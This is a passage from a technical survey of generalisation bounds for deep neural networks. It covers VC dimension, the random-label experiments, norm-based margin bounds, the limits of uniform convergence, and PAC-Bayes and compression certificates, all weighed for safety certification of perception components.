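The upper limit comes from counting cells in the space of weights, as with the lines in the plane earlier. For each of n fixed images, a first-layer unit switches on or off where its weighted sum crosses zero, and these boundaries cut the space into cells. Within a cell, the set of first-layer units that are on for each image doesn't change, so the sums in the second layer are polynomials in the weights. The zeros of these polynomials cut each cell into smaller ones, and later layers do the same. Each layer splits a cell into a number of pieces that grows at most like a power of n, whose exponent is the number of weights up to that layer. These exponents add up to at most W·L. Shattering n images requires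 at least 2^n cells, which limits n to the order of W·L·log W.

The lower limit comes from networks that store labels in the digits of their weights, much as the sine classifier does with its single parameter. One construction by Bartlett and colleagues has 53 layers and 1,322 weights, and it shatters 10,000 points. A thousand of the weights hold ten binary digits each, and each digit is the label of one point. The first layer selects a weight, and the remaining layers strip off its digits until they reach the right one. The lower limit shows that the upper limit cannot be improved much for networks in general. It does not give the VC dimension of any particular perception component, because nobody would build a network this way to find runways.

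### The arithmetic for 25.6 million weights

ResNet-50, a common image network, has about 25.6 million weights in 50 layers, so W·L·log W is around 3 × 10^10, leaving out the constant. Suppose that a two-class network of this size has a VC dimension of only 25.6 million, one per weight, and is trained on 1.28 million labelled images, the size of the training set in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The network then has 20 weights for every training image.

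The bound is vacuous because a class with this VC dimension can shatter some set of 2.56 million images, as many as the sample and the ghost sample combined, so the proof must allow for every possible labelling. The gap term first drops below 1 at about 69 million images. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 10^11 images, 80,000 times as many as ImageNet has. If the VC dimension h is 3 × 10^10, the requirement rises to about 10^14. For one finished network, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same tolerance at δ = 0.05 with 738 fresh images.

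Counting the possible weight settings, a cruder method, does not give a better bound. With 32 bits per weight, the formula for a finite class gives an upper bound of about 15 on the gap, or 1,500 percentage points.

### Networks that learn random labels

These figures are for the worst case over all images and all functions the network could compute. Real images might be easier, and the training algorithm might reach only a small fraction of those functions. The algorithm is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. If SGD reached only a simple subset of the functions, applying the classical theory to that subset would explain why trained networks do well.

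Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They randomised every label in the CIFAR-10 training set, which contains 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and trained standard networks on it without changing the algorithm's settings. They did the same with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives their results without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

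| Network | Images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and they began to converge on them sooner than on real photographs with random labels. When the team randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

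Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same spot. The network has one ReLU unit per input, with a threshold just below that input's position, so each unit responds only to its own input and those further along. Setting the output weights in order from the start of the line then corrects each label in turn. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, this construction requires about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

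The experiment has narrower implications than its fame suggests. Random labels on real photographs are a legitimate distribution P, in which label and image are unrelated. On that distribution the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points. A bound calculated from only the architecture and the images must be at least that large to be valid, and it gives the same figure for the true labels, where the gap was about 14 points. The same limit applies to any capacity measure that ignores both the labels and the training algorithm. Taking the algorithm into account is not enough if the measure still ignores the labels. Uniform stability, for example, measures the most that replacing one training example can change the loss, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it is the same for both sets of labels.

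The usual methods of preventing memorisation do not explain the results either. The small Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy on true labels without random cropping and weight decay, and 89.05% with them, so most of its accuracy does not depend on them. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 91% of the random labels even with dropout and weight decay. However, a version of AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was used.

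Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that the networks do not have a simple class of functions "even in the effective sense". This holds for the class of all functions that training can reach across all labellings. But the functions it reaches on true labels alone might still form a small set, which the experiment does not test. Most later work tried to describe such a set.

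### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

A count treats a weight of 0.001 and a weight of 100 alike. The next generation of bounds took the sizes of the weights into account. Many of these bounds use Rademacher complexity, which appeared earlier for linear functions. Toss a coin for each of the n images to get labels σ₁ to σₙ, each +1 or −1, find the function in the class that agrees with them best, and average over the tosses:

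Rad(F) = average over σ of [ max over f in F of (1/n) · (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ]

A single fixed function scores 0 on average, and a class of yes-or-no functions that can produce every labelling of these images scores 1. The bound states that the gap for the 0-1 loss is at most Rad(F) plus a small term that depends on n and δ. Unlike the VC dimension, this measure uses the team's own images instead of the worst ones. But the definition closely resembles the random-label experiment, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the value for their networks is close to 1, which again makes the bound vacuous.

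Restricting the class to networks with small weights should lower its complexity, but the 0-1 loss depends only on a network's decisions, and halving all the weights in the last layer changes none of them. The bounds therefore use margins. A network gives each image class a score, and its margin on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is at least some γ, and falls in a straight line in between. Because this loss changes gradually with the margin, a class of networks whose outputs respond only slowly to changes in the input has low complexity under it.

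Margins alone can mislead, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without making the network any more accurate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore calls it critical to normalise margins, which means dividing them by a measure of the weights' size.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, normalise by the spectral norm. The spectral norm s of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. ReLU units never stretch anything, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much the whole network can magnify a difference between two images. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ satisfy

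R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + Õ( B·S·ln(w) / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ) )

S = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here R̂_γ(f) is at most the fraction of training images with a margin of γ or less, B is the typical length of an input, w is the width of the widest layer, and bᵢ measures how far layer i's weights are from a reference matrix fixed in advance. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

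The proof again replaces an infinite class with a finite list, but each function now only has to be close to an entry on the list rather than identical to one. The first step finds a finite set of matrices that approximates every first layer on the sample. An error in this approximation can grow by a factor of s₂ in the second layer, s₃ in the third, and so on, which is why the spectral norms are multiplied together in the bound. The length of the full list then bounds the Rademacher complexity.

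Unlike VC dimension, this bound can distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with both. The product of spectral norms was much larger for the random labels, and it rose together with the gap between test and training error. It kept growing after that gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. They used the bound to compare whole distributions of margins and did not reduce it to a single number for each network.

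The number would have been large. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights and working out how much noise the margins can absorb. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, set out the steps. Without constants and logarithms, its gap term is

(B·L·√w / (γ√n)) · (s₁ · … · s_L) · D

where D combines how far each layer has moved from its starting weights, relative to its spectral norm. Take a network with 5 layers of 1,024 units, inputs of length 10, a margin of 10 and 60,000 images. The first factor is then 0.65. If every spectral norm is 2 and every layer has moved by twice its spectral norm, the product is 32 and D is 4.5, so the gap term comes to about 93, or 9,300%. Even with all spectral norms at 1, which would be unusually tame, the result is 2.9.

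Gerchinovitz and colleagues list a bound by Golowich and others that is called size-independent because it contains neither the width nor the number of weights. Its main term is proportional to the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights). But width still affects the bound through those norms. A layer of 1,024 units that merely copies its input has a Frobenius norm of 32, and the product for five such layers is about 34 million.

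### Can the measures at least rank networks?

A bound that is too large by a constant factor could still identify the better of two networks, but the number of weights is unreliable even for this. In experiments by Belkin and others, test error first fell as models grew, then rose to a peak near the size at which they could just fit the training data, and fell again beyond it. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give an exact formula for the same pattern, called double descent, in linear regression with many random features. VC dimension keeps rising as weights are added, but if the signal has ten times the variance of the noise, the excess error is 9 times the noise variance at 0.9 weights per example, about 11 times at 1.1 and about 5 times at 1.5.

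Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large comparison of generalisation measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with varied common training settings, and tested how well over 40 measures predicted which networks had larger generalisation gaps. Measures of how sensitive the training loss is to changes in the weights did best. Several norm-based measures, including some taken from the bounds above, tended to be higher for networks with smaller gaps.

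*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) evaluated each measure by the setting in which it did worst, because an average over thousands of networks can hide systematic failures. By that standard, no measure was better than a coin toss at predicting whether a change in training would widen or narrow the generalisation gap.

The position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, by Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025), extended the criticism to measures calculated from trained networks. One example is the path norm, which adds up products of weights along every route through the network. A small change in the learning rate, or a switch to another variant of SGD, can make measures like this rise with the number of training images instead of falling, while hardly affecting how the network performs. A developer could therefore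 improve such a measure without improving the network, so it is poor evidence in a safety argument, even as a relative score.

### Bounds that grow with the data

More training data should always reduce a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on networks with 5 layers of 1,024 units trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10, so that runs on different amounts of data were comparable.

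As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n. As a result, the bounds of Bartlett and of Neyshabur grew at least as fast as n^0.68, whereas the old VC bound, however large, shrinks as data are added. With 16 times as many images, the test error fell by a factor of about 3.3, while those two bounds rose by a factor of at least 6.6.

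These runs updated the weights after every image. The bounds behaved better when each update used more images, so their growth is not a general property of deep learning. Still, Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself and not a poor choice of norm, and they argued this with an example small enough to work out by hand.

Each input has a useful part and a noisy part. The useful part is 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. Say that there are n = 1,000 training examples and that the noisy part has a million independent Gaussian coordinates, scaled so that its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds y times the input for every training example. Multiply the classifier's output by the correct label, so that a positive result means a correct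 answer:

- On a new input, the useful part contributes 4. The noise is almost at right angles to the noise in the weights, so it contributes only about ±1. The classifier errs on roughly 4 new inputs in 100,000.
- On a training input, the weights contain that input's own noise, which adds about 32. The result is about 36, and the training error is zero.
- Now reverse the noise in every training input and keep the useful parts and the labels. The result is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one of these mirrored examples wrong.

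Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored sample is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence lets us exclude a fraction δ of unlucky samples, but we must exclude the same samples for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples, both the sample and its mirror image remain. Training goes well on at least one of these samples, and the resulting classifier has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the mirrored sample. Any uniform bound must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1 between true error and sample error.

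The random-label experiment left open the possibility that a uniform bound could work over a smaller class of classifiers, but this argument rules that out for this example. The class here contains only the classifiers that this algorithm produces on this distribution, all with tiny true errors. Any smaller class would leave out some of them, so a better choice of norm cannot make a uniform bound work.

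Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. As the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell in proportion to 1/√n. They then moved every training example to the other sphere and flipped its label, which produces an equally likely sample, and the network misclassified all of it. They measured this effect but did not prove it. They conjecture that SGD in general finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training data, which rarely affect new inputs but cause uniform convergence to fail.

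The result concerns two-sided bounds, and this limit matters for safety. The classifier looks far worse on the mirrored sample than it really is, which is harmless, because a team that certifies a perception component needs protection only against a network that looks better than it is. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but they add that existing techniques all bound both sides and are not easy to make one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

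### A reply through a second predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2019) accept the counterexample but dispute that it makes uniform convergence useless. They first note that the learning problem in such counterexamples changes as the sample size n grows, because the number of dimensions always exceeds n. Classical uniform convergence concerns a fixed problem with a growing sample, so they define a version for a sequence of growing problems. This version fails in the counterexample.

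Their remedy is to apply uniform convergence to a stand-in. Let f be the trained predictor and g a second one, a surrogate, that stays close to f but belongs to a better-behaved class. On average over samples,

R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f)]

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence, and other arguments can handle the outer two. In linear regression with more features than examples, f is given by the smallest weights that fit the noisy labels exactly. Negrea and colleagues prove that no class likely to contain f has a small uniform bound. Their surrogate g uses the smallest weights that fit the same examples with the noise removed from the labels. The class of these surrogates does converge uniformly if the features satisfy a condition found by Bartlett and others. An earlier version of the paper claimed this under a slightly weaker condition, until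 Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error. In a second example, modelled on the mirrored-noise example, discarding a few bits of information about the training data gives a suitable surrogate.

This defence succeeds as an explanation because it shows how much of the good performance uniform convergence can account for. It is much less useful to a team that wants a number for its own network, because the team has no noise-free labels to train g on and does not know either of the two true errors compared in the first bracket.

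### Why no formula can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger, 2023) shows that when a network is large enough to fit arbitrary labels, no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be tight for every distribution and every learning algorithm. This result applies to all the margin bounds above.

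A simplified version of the argument compares two worlds. In both, there are vastly more possible images than training examples, and a coin toss decides each image's correct label. In the first world, the algorithm happens always to output the function with all the correct labels, so its true error is 0%. In the second, it memorises the training labels and guesses the rest at random, so its true error is about 50%. In both worlds, the trained function is a random labelling of all images that agrees with the training set. A formula that uses only the training set and the trained function therefore gives each answer equally often in both. If it is valid in the second world, it must usually allow an error of about 50%, which is far too pessimistic in the first.

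The formula could also take the algorithm into account, which would distinguish these two worlds. For such bounds, Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns well on some distributions, then in the same setting no bound can be tight for it on all distributions. A useful bound therefore has to rely on some property of the distribution at hand, which the team must either assume or measure. The result does not restrict estimates from fresh labelled images, because these contain information that the training set and the network lack.

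### The theorems are true but uninformative here

The classical bounds are theorems, so deep learning has not refuted statistical learning theory and could not, although people sometimes conclude that it has. Sterkenburg and colleagues write that the conditions of the classical results are not met, since the class is not simple. More exactly, a single fixed architecture has a finite VC dimension, so the theorem does apply, but the bound it gives on the gap is above 100%. The small Inception network's gaps of 90 points on random labels and 14 points on true labels are both consistent with that bound.

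A vacuous bound is not evidence that a runway detector is unsafe, because a method can work well without a finite VC dimension, as the nearest-neighbour classifier showed. It is not evidence of safety either, so citing the VC bound for a network with millions of weights adds nothing to a certification file, even though the theorem is sound.

Noisy labels also limit how small the gap can be. If careful annotators disagree so often that even the best possible function errs on 3% of images, a network that fits all its training labels has a gap of at least 3 points, no matter how many images the team collects. Sterkenburg and colleagues call bounds in this situation vacuous because they cannot shrink to zero. Such bounds need not be vacuous in the stricter sense used here, and a proof that the gap is at most 3 points would be welcome in most safety cases.

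The VC dimension of ReLU networks has been known up to constant factors since 2017 for all practical depths, but researchers are still developing norm-based bounds. Yi and colleagues criticise earlier norm-based bounds for assuming that a network is equally sensitive to noise in all its weights. They derive bounds that let the sensitivity vary with the architecture, and show that these are comparable to or tighter than the previous results.

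Why SGD finds networks that generalise remains an open question. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for linear models that start from zero weights, it finds the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the data. But the norm predicts generalisation poorly. On MNIST, better image preprocessing raised it from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error. Many recent explanations are based on the broader idea that training tends to produce simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems link good generalisation to simple classes of functions. They know of no theorem that links it to the simplicity of an individual function.

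Non-vacuous bounds exist by 2026, but they rely on other methods. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze the 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50 and classified ImageNet pictures by a vote among the most similar examples in the network's last hidden layer. This classifier had an error of 26.5% on about 10,000 held-out images. Their bound on its true error, calculated without using the number of weights, is 28.9% at δ = 0.05.

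## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

For a finite class of K functions, the union bound usually gives each function an equal share, δ/K, of the allowed failure probability δ, but the proof also works with unequal shares. A team can give larger shares to the functions it expects training to find, provided it fixes the shares before seeing the data and they add up to at most δ. Compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds both use this freedom, and they account for most of the non-vacuous bounds for image networks.

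### A bound that depends on file size

Write δ·π(f) for the share of function f, where the numbers π(f) add up to at most 1. Applying the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to each function with its own share shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f on the list satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered, because shares such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

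File sizes are a convenient way to set the shares. If a file format for networks has no valid file that is the beginning of another, and the file for f has b bits, then the numbers 2^(−b) for all networks add up to at most 1. Setting π(f) = 2^(−b) makes the term ln(1/π(f)) equal to b·ln 2, or about 0.69b. A network that compresses into a short file therefore has a small gap term, however many weights it had before compression.

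Suppose a compressed digit classifier takes up 3,000 bits and misreads 4% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST. With δ = 0.05, 3,000 ln 2 is about 2,079 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Their sum divided by 120,000, twice the number of images, is 0.0174, whose square root is 0.132. Adding this to the 4% training error gives a true error of at most 17.2%, with probability at least 95%.

A sharper inequality improves on this without any more data. Hoeffding's inequality makes the same allowance at every error rate, but a sample error fluctuates much less when mistakes are rare. The binary relative entropy takes this into account:

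kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. Chernoff's inequality, in the same weighted union bound, gives

kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)) ≤ (b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

whenever the true error is above the sample error. In the example the right-hand side is 0.0347. The largest p for which kl(0.04‖p) stays within that limit is 11.3%, so this is the new bound.

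The compression bound, unlike the VC bound, can differ between true and random labels. A network that reproduces 60,000 random labels from ten classes needs a file averaging at least 3.32 bits per image, because the labels contain that much information. The right-hand side of the bound is then at least ln 10, so even with zero training error the bound on the error is at least 90%, the error rate of guessing. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, proved more generally that a method that tends to overfit cannot produce networks that compress beyond a certain limit.

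The team has to choose the format before it sees the data. Otherwise it could invent one in which a single bit stands for its trained network, and the bound would be invalid.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A file specifies one exact setting of the weights, although many nearby settings usually work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds use this fact by covering a distribution over networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.) The prior, π, is a distribution over networks that the team fixes before seeing the data, and the posterior, Q, is one that it chooses afterwards. Most papers write P for the prior, but here P already stands for the input distribution. The bound holds for any prior, so the prior does not have to be a correct belief, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

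The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(Q‖π) = average over f drawn from Q of ln( Q(f)/π(f) )

If Q equals π, the divergence is zero. If Q is π restricted to a set with prior probability 1/1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If Q always picks the same function f from a list, the divergence is ln(1/π(f)), as in the compression bound.

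Write R(Q) and R̂(Q) for the average true error and average sample error of networks drawn from Q. The proof has four steps:

1. For one fixed network, consider exp(n·kl(R̂(f)‖R(f))). Averaged over all the samples that could have been drawn, it is at most 2√n, if n is at least 8.
2. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the limit still holds after averaging over networks drawn from π. By Markov's inequality, this average over π exceeds 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of samples.
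3. A change of measure turns this fact about π into one about Q. For any function g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖π) + ln(average of e^g under π). To see why, rewrite the average under π as an average under Q in which each term is multiplied by π(f)/Q(f). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives the inequality.
4. Set g = n·kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)). Because kl is convex, its value at the average errors is at most its average value.

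The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Step 3 works for all posteriors at once, so the team may choose Q after looking at the data. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) credits this form to Langford and Seeger, and a later improvement to Maurer.

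For a neural network, the prior and posterior are usually Gaussian, with independent noise on every weight. If the prior for one weight has a standard deviation of 1, a posterior with the same centre adds 6.4 to the divergence when its standard deviation is 0.001, but only 0.32 when it is 0.5. The divergence is therefore small if the network still works when its weights are very noisy. But even 0.32 per weight is too much for a large network. With a million weights and 60,000 images, an average of 0.06 per weight makes the right-hand side 1, which gives a bound of 63% even if the sample error is zero.

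### The first figures for image networks

In the early 2000s, Langford and Caruana calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units by testing how much noise each weight could tolerate. This method does not work for a large network, where a single weight often has almost no effect. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) instead started from an ordinary trained network and used SGD to adjust the mean and noise variance of every weight, minimising the PAC-Bayes bound itself with a smooth loss in place of the 0-1 loss. They chose the variance of the prior from a list fixed in advance and used a union bound to account for that choice.

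Dziugaite and Roy obtained PAC-Bayes error bounds of between 16% and 22% on a two-class version of MNIST, for networks with up to millions of weights. Held-out images gave bounds of about 3% for the same task. The PAC-Bayes bounds were loose, but Dziugaite and Roy believed they were the first non-vacuous ones for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

Zhou and colleagues used compression to extend the approach to ImageNet. Their method sets many weights to zero and rounds the rest to a few shared values. The compressed file stores the positions of the remaining weights, the shared values, and which value each weight takes. The method then adds Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, which lowers the divergence if the network tolerates the noise. The resulting upper bounds on the error rate were 96.5% on ImageNet and 46% on MNIST.

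Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks further by training them within a small subspace of the weights. This reduced the compressed MNIST network from 6.23 KB to 0.38 KB (about 3,000 bits) and the error bound to 11.55%. The compressed ImageNet network shrank from 358 KB to 46.3 KB, but its bound fell only to 94.1%.

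Calling a bound such as 94.1% non-vacuous can be misleading. The kl form always gives a bound below 100% if the divergence is finite and the sample error is below 100%, because kl(q‖p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. Random guessing is a more useful baseline, with an error of 99.9% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 94.1% bound is lower than that, which proves that the network learned something, but it is too high to justify approving a perception component.

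The table compares the main results. Apart from the first row, the test errors come from a comparison by Göring and colleagues, and a dash means that the comparison gives no test error.

| Work | Data set | Error from guessing | What the bound covers | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 50% | randomised network | 16–22% | about 3% or less |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 90% | compressed network | 46% | about 1% |
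| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.9% | compressed network | 96.5% | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and others | MNIST | 90% | randomised network | about 2.3% | about 1.4% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 90% | compressed network | 11.55% | about 1% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90% | compressed network | 58.2% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 99% | compressed network | 94.6% | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.9% | compressed network | 94.1% | – |
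| Göring and colleagues | MNIST | 90% | trained ResNet-18 | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90% | trained ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 99% | trained ResNet-50 | 44.6% | 19.4% |

The entry for Pérez-Ortiz and others (2021) has one of the smallest gaps in the table, at less than one percentage point. Their method can learn the prior from part of the training data, which changes the kind of evidence the bound provides.

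### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some of the looseness comes from measuring distance between weights when only the function matters. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit, including its bias term, and halving those leading out leaves the network's function unchanged but can change KL(Q‖π) a great deal. In the preprint *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) search for the rescaling that makes the divergence smallest. The bound still applies because it holds for every posterior, including a rescaled one. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the divergence typically fell by a factor of about four and the bound by a factor of about two, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

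García-Pérez and colleagues improved the formulas that approximate the kl bound. Writing K for its right-hand side, one of their results is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + K + √( 2·R̂(Q)·K )

For the earlier example, with a sample error of 4% and K = 0.0347, this gives a bound of 12.7%. The square-root form gives 17.2% and the exact inversion gives 11.3%. A computer can do the exact inversion instantly, so these formulas matter mainly during training, when SGD requires an expression to minimise. García-Pérez and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but Lotfi and colleagues reported a bound of 58.2% three years earlier.

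In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Than and Phan (2025) aim to certify a trained network without adding noise or compressing it. Göring and colleagues describe Than and Phan's method as relying on a pre-chosen partition of the data. An impossibility result by Gastpar and colleagues implies that a bound of this type cannot be tight in every case if it uses only the training set and the trained network.

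Two preprints from 2026, neither peer-reviewed, claim bounds that do not depend on the number of weights. In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, Vashishtha (2026) puts the prior on data distributions instead of weights. A Dirichlet process, which generates distributions at random, produces data sets, and training on each one gives a network. The preprint reports bounds of about 9% for convolutional networks on MNIST, but its proof does not support them.

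The proof bounds the divergence between the two distributions over networks by the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. The calculation then replaces the latter with a smaller value by dividing the data space into 256 cells and ignoring all differences within a cell. The proof does not show that this smaller value is an upper bound. The full divergence between the Dirichlet processes is infinite for the smooth prior in the experiments, because data sets from the posterior contain the exact training images and those from the prior almost never do.

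The theorem permits a single cell, which makes the divergence term zero for any data. For 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, the formula would then limit the gap to 0.9 percentage points, even for networks that had memorised random labels and had a true error of 90%.

In the other preprint, Göring and colleagues, whose ImageNet result with frozen features appeared earlier, also certify networks trained from scratch. They split the training images into five parts and retrain the network five times, leaving out a different part each time. Each retrained network can then be tested on the images it was not trained on. The deployed network, trained on all the images, can err only where the retrained network errs or where the two disagree. Göring and colleagues measure the disagreement on further images, which do not need labels.

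The retrained network's error rate is at most the error rate of a second classifier plus the rate at which the two disagree. The second classifier takes a vote among the training examples most similar to the input in the network's last hidden layer. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the vote was wrong on 5.7% of images and differed from the retrained network on 1.8%, while the retrained and deployed networks disagreed on 1.2%. With allowances for sampling error, the bound is 12.4%.

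This argument is sound if the images are i.i.d., but it amounts to an indirect held-out test. The images left out have labels, so a team could score the retrained network on them directly and get a tighter bound. The vote is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows whether the last hidden layer separates the classes. When Göring and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in the hidden layers, training accuracy stayed near 100% but test accuracy fell towards chance.

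With frozen features from DINOv2, a large pretrained model, the lowest bounds are 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet. They apply to the vote and hold only if the pretraining did not depend on the images used for the bound. Göring and colleagues also build and test the vote on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of 10,000 photographs. Because both steps use that collection, the bound does not carry over from one distribution to another, although they report that the certificate "extends to distribution shift". The gap is wider on ImageNet-V2, about 5.5 points instead of 2.2. The small test set, some 2,000 images, is enough to explain this under their own formula, but they attribute it to the harder setting.

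### Which network has the guarantee

The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network that draws new weights from Q for every image. An aircraft or car would normally run one fixed network, often the one at the centre of Q, and the bound does not cover it. Dziugaite and Roy say that tighter control of that network's error has yet to be achieved.

A bound on the average true error under Q gives a much weaker guarantee for a team that draws one network from Q and keeps it. If the average is at most 2.3%, then by Markov's inequality at most a tenth of the networks drawn from Q can have a true error above 23%. A majority vote over Q has a stronger guarantee. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the networks are wrong, so the error of the vote is at most twice the average, or 4.6%. But the vote requires running many networks on each image.

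Another way to bound the error of the network without noise is to use margins. Yi and colleagues describe the usual condition: with probability at least one half, the noise changes the network's output scores by less than a quarter of the margin γ on every possible input. If this condition is met, the bound also holds for the network without noise, provided that training images with a margin of γ or less count as errors. Many of the norm-based bounds are derived this way, and they are vacuous for ordinary image networks.

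Noise also makes the randomised network less accurate. Göring and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%. A vote based on the noisy network's last hidden layer was still right 84% of the time. This suggests that the final layer, which turns features into class scores, is especially sensitive to noise and may be part of the reason PAC-Bayes bounds are loose.

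Compression bounds have a simpler remedy, at least when they involve no added noise. The compressed network is fixed, so the team can deploy it instead of the original if it accepts any accuracy lost in compression. A bound calculated for the compressed network does not apply to the original unless the team also shows how often the two disagree.

### Priors learned from part of the data

A random prior is usually far from any useful network, so the divergence is large. To reduce it, a team can split its training data in two, train a network on the first part and centre the prior on that network. The prior is independent of the second part, so the bound is valid when evaluated on that part, with n equal to the number of images in it. The posterior may use all the data.

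If the posterior stays at the prior, the divergence is zero and the bound becomes

kl(R̂(π)‖R(π)) ≤ ln(2√n/δ) / n

where R̂(π) is the error on images that played no part in choosing π. This is a held-out test. With 30,000 such images, an error of 1% on them and δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes bound is 1.26%. Chernoff's inequality for a network fixed in advance gives 1.15% from the same images.

García-Pérez and colleagues report that, in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and others, the posteriors hardly differed from the learned priors and performed no better. They exclude learned priors from their own work because they consider the approach, on such tasks, equivalent to a train-test split with added complexity.

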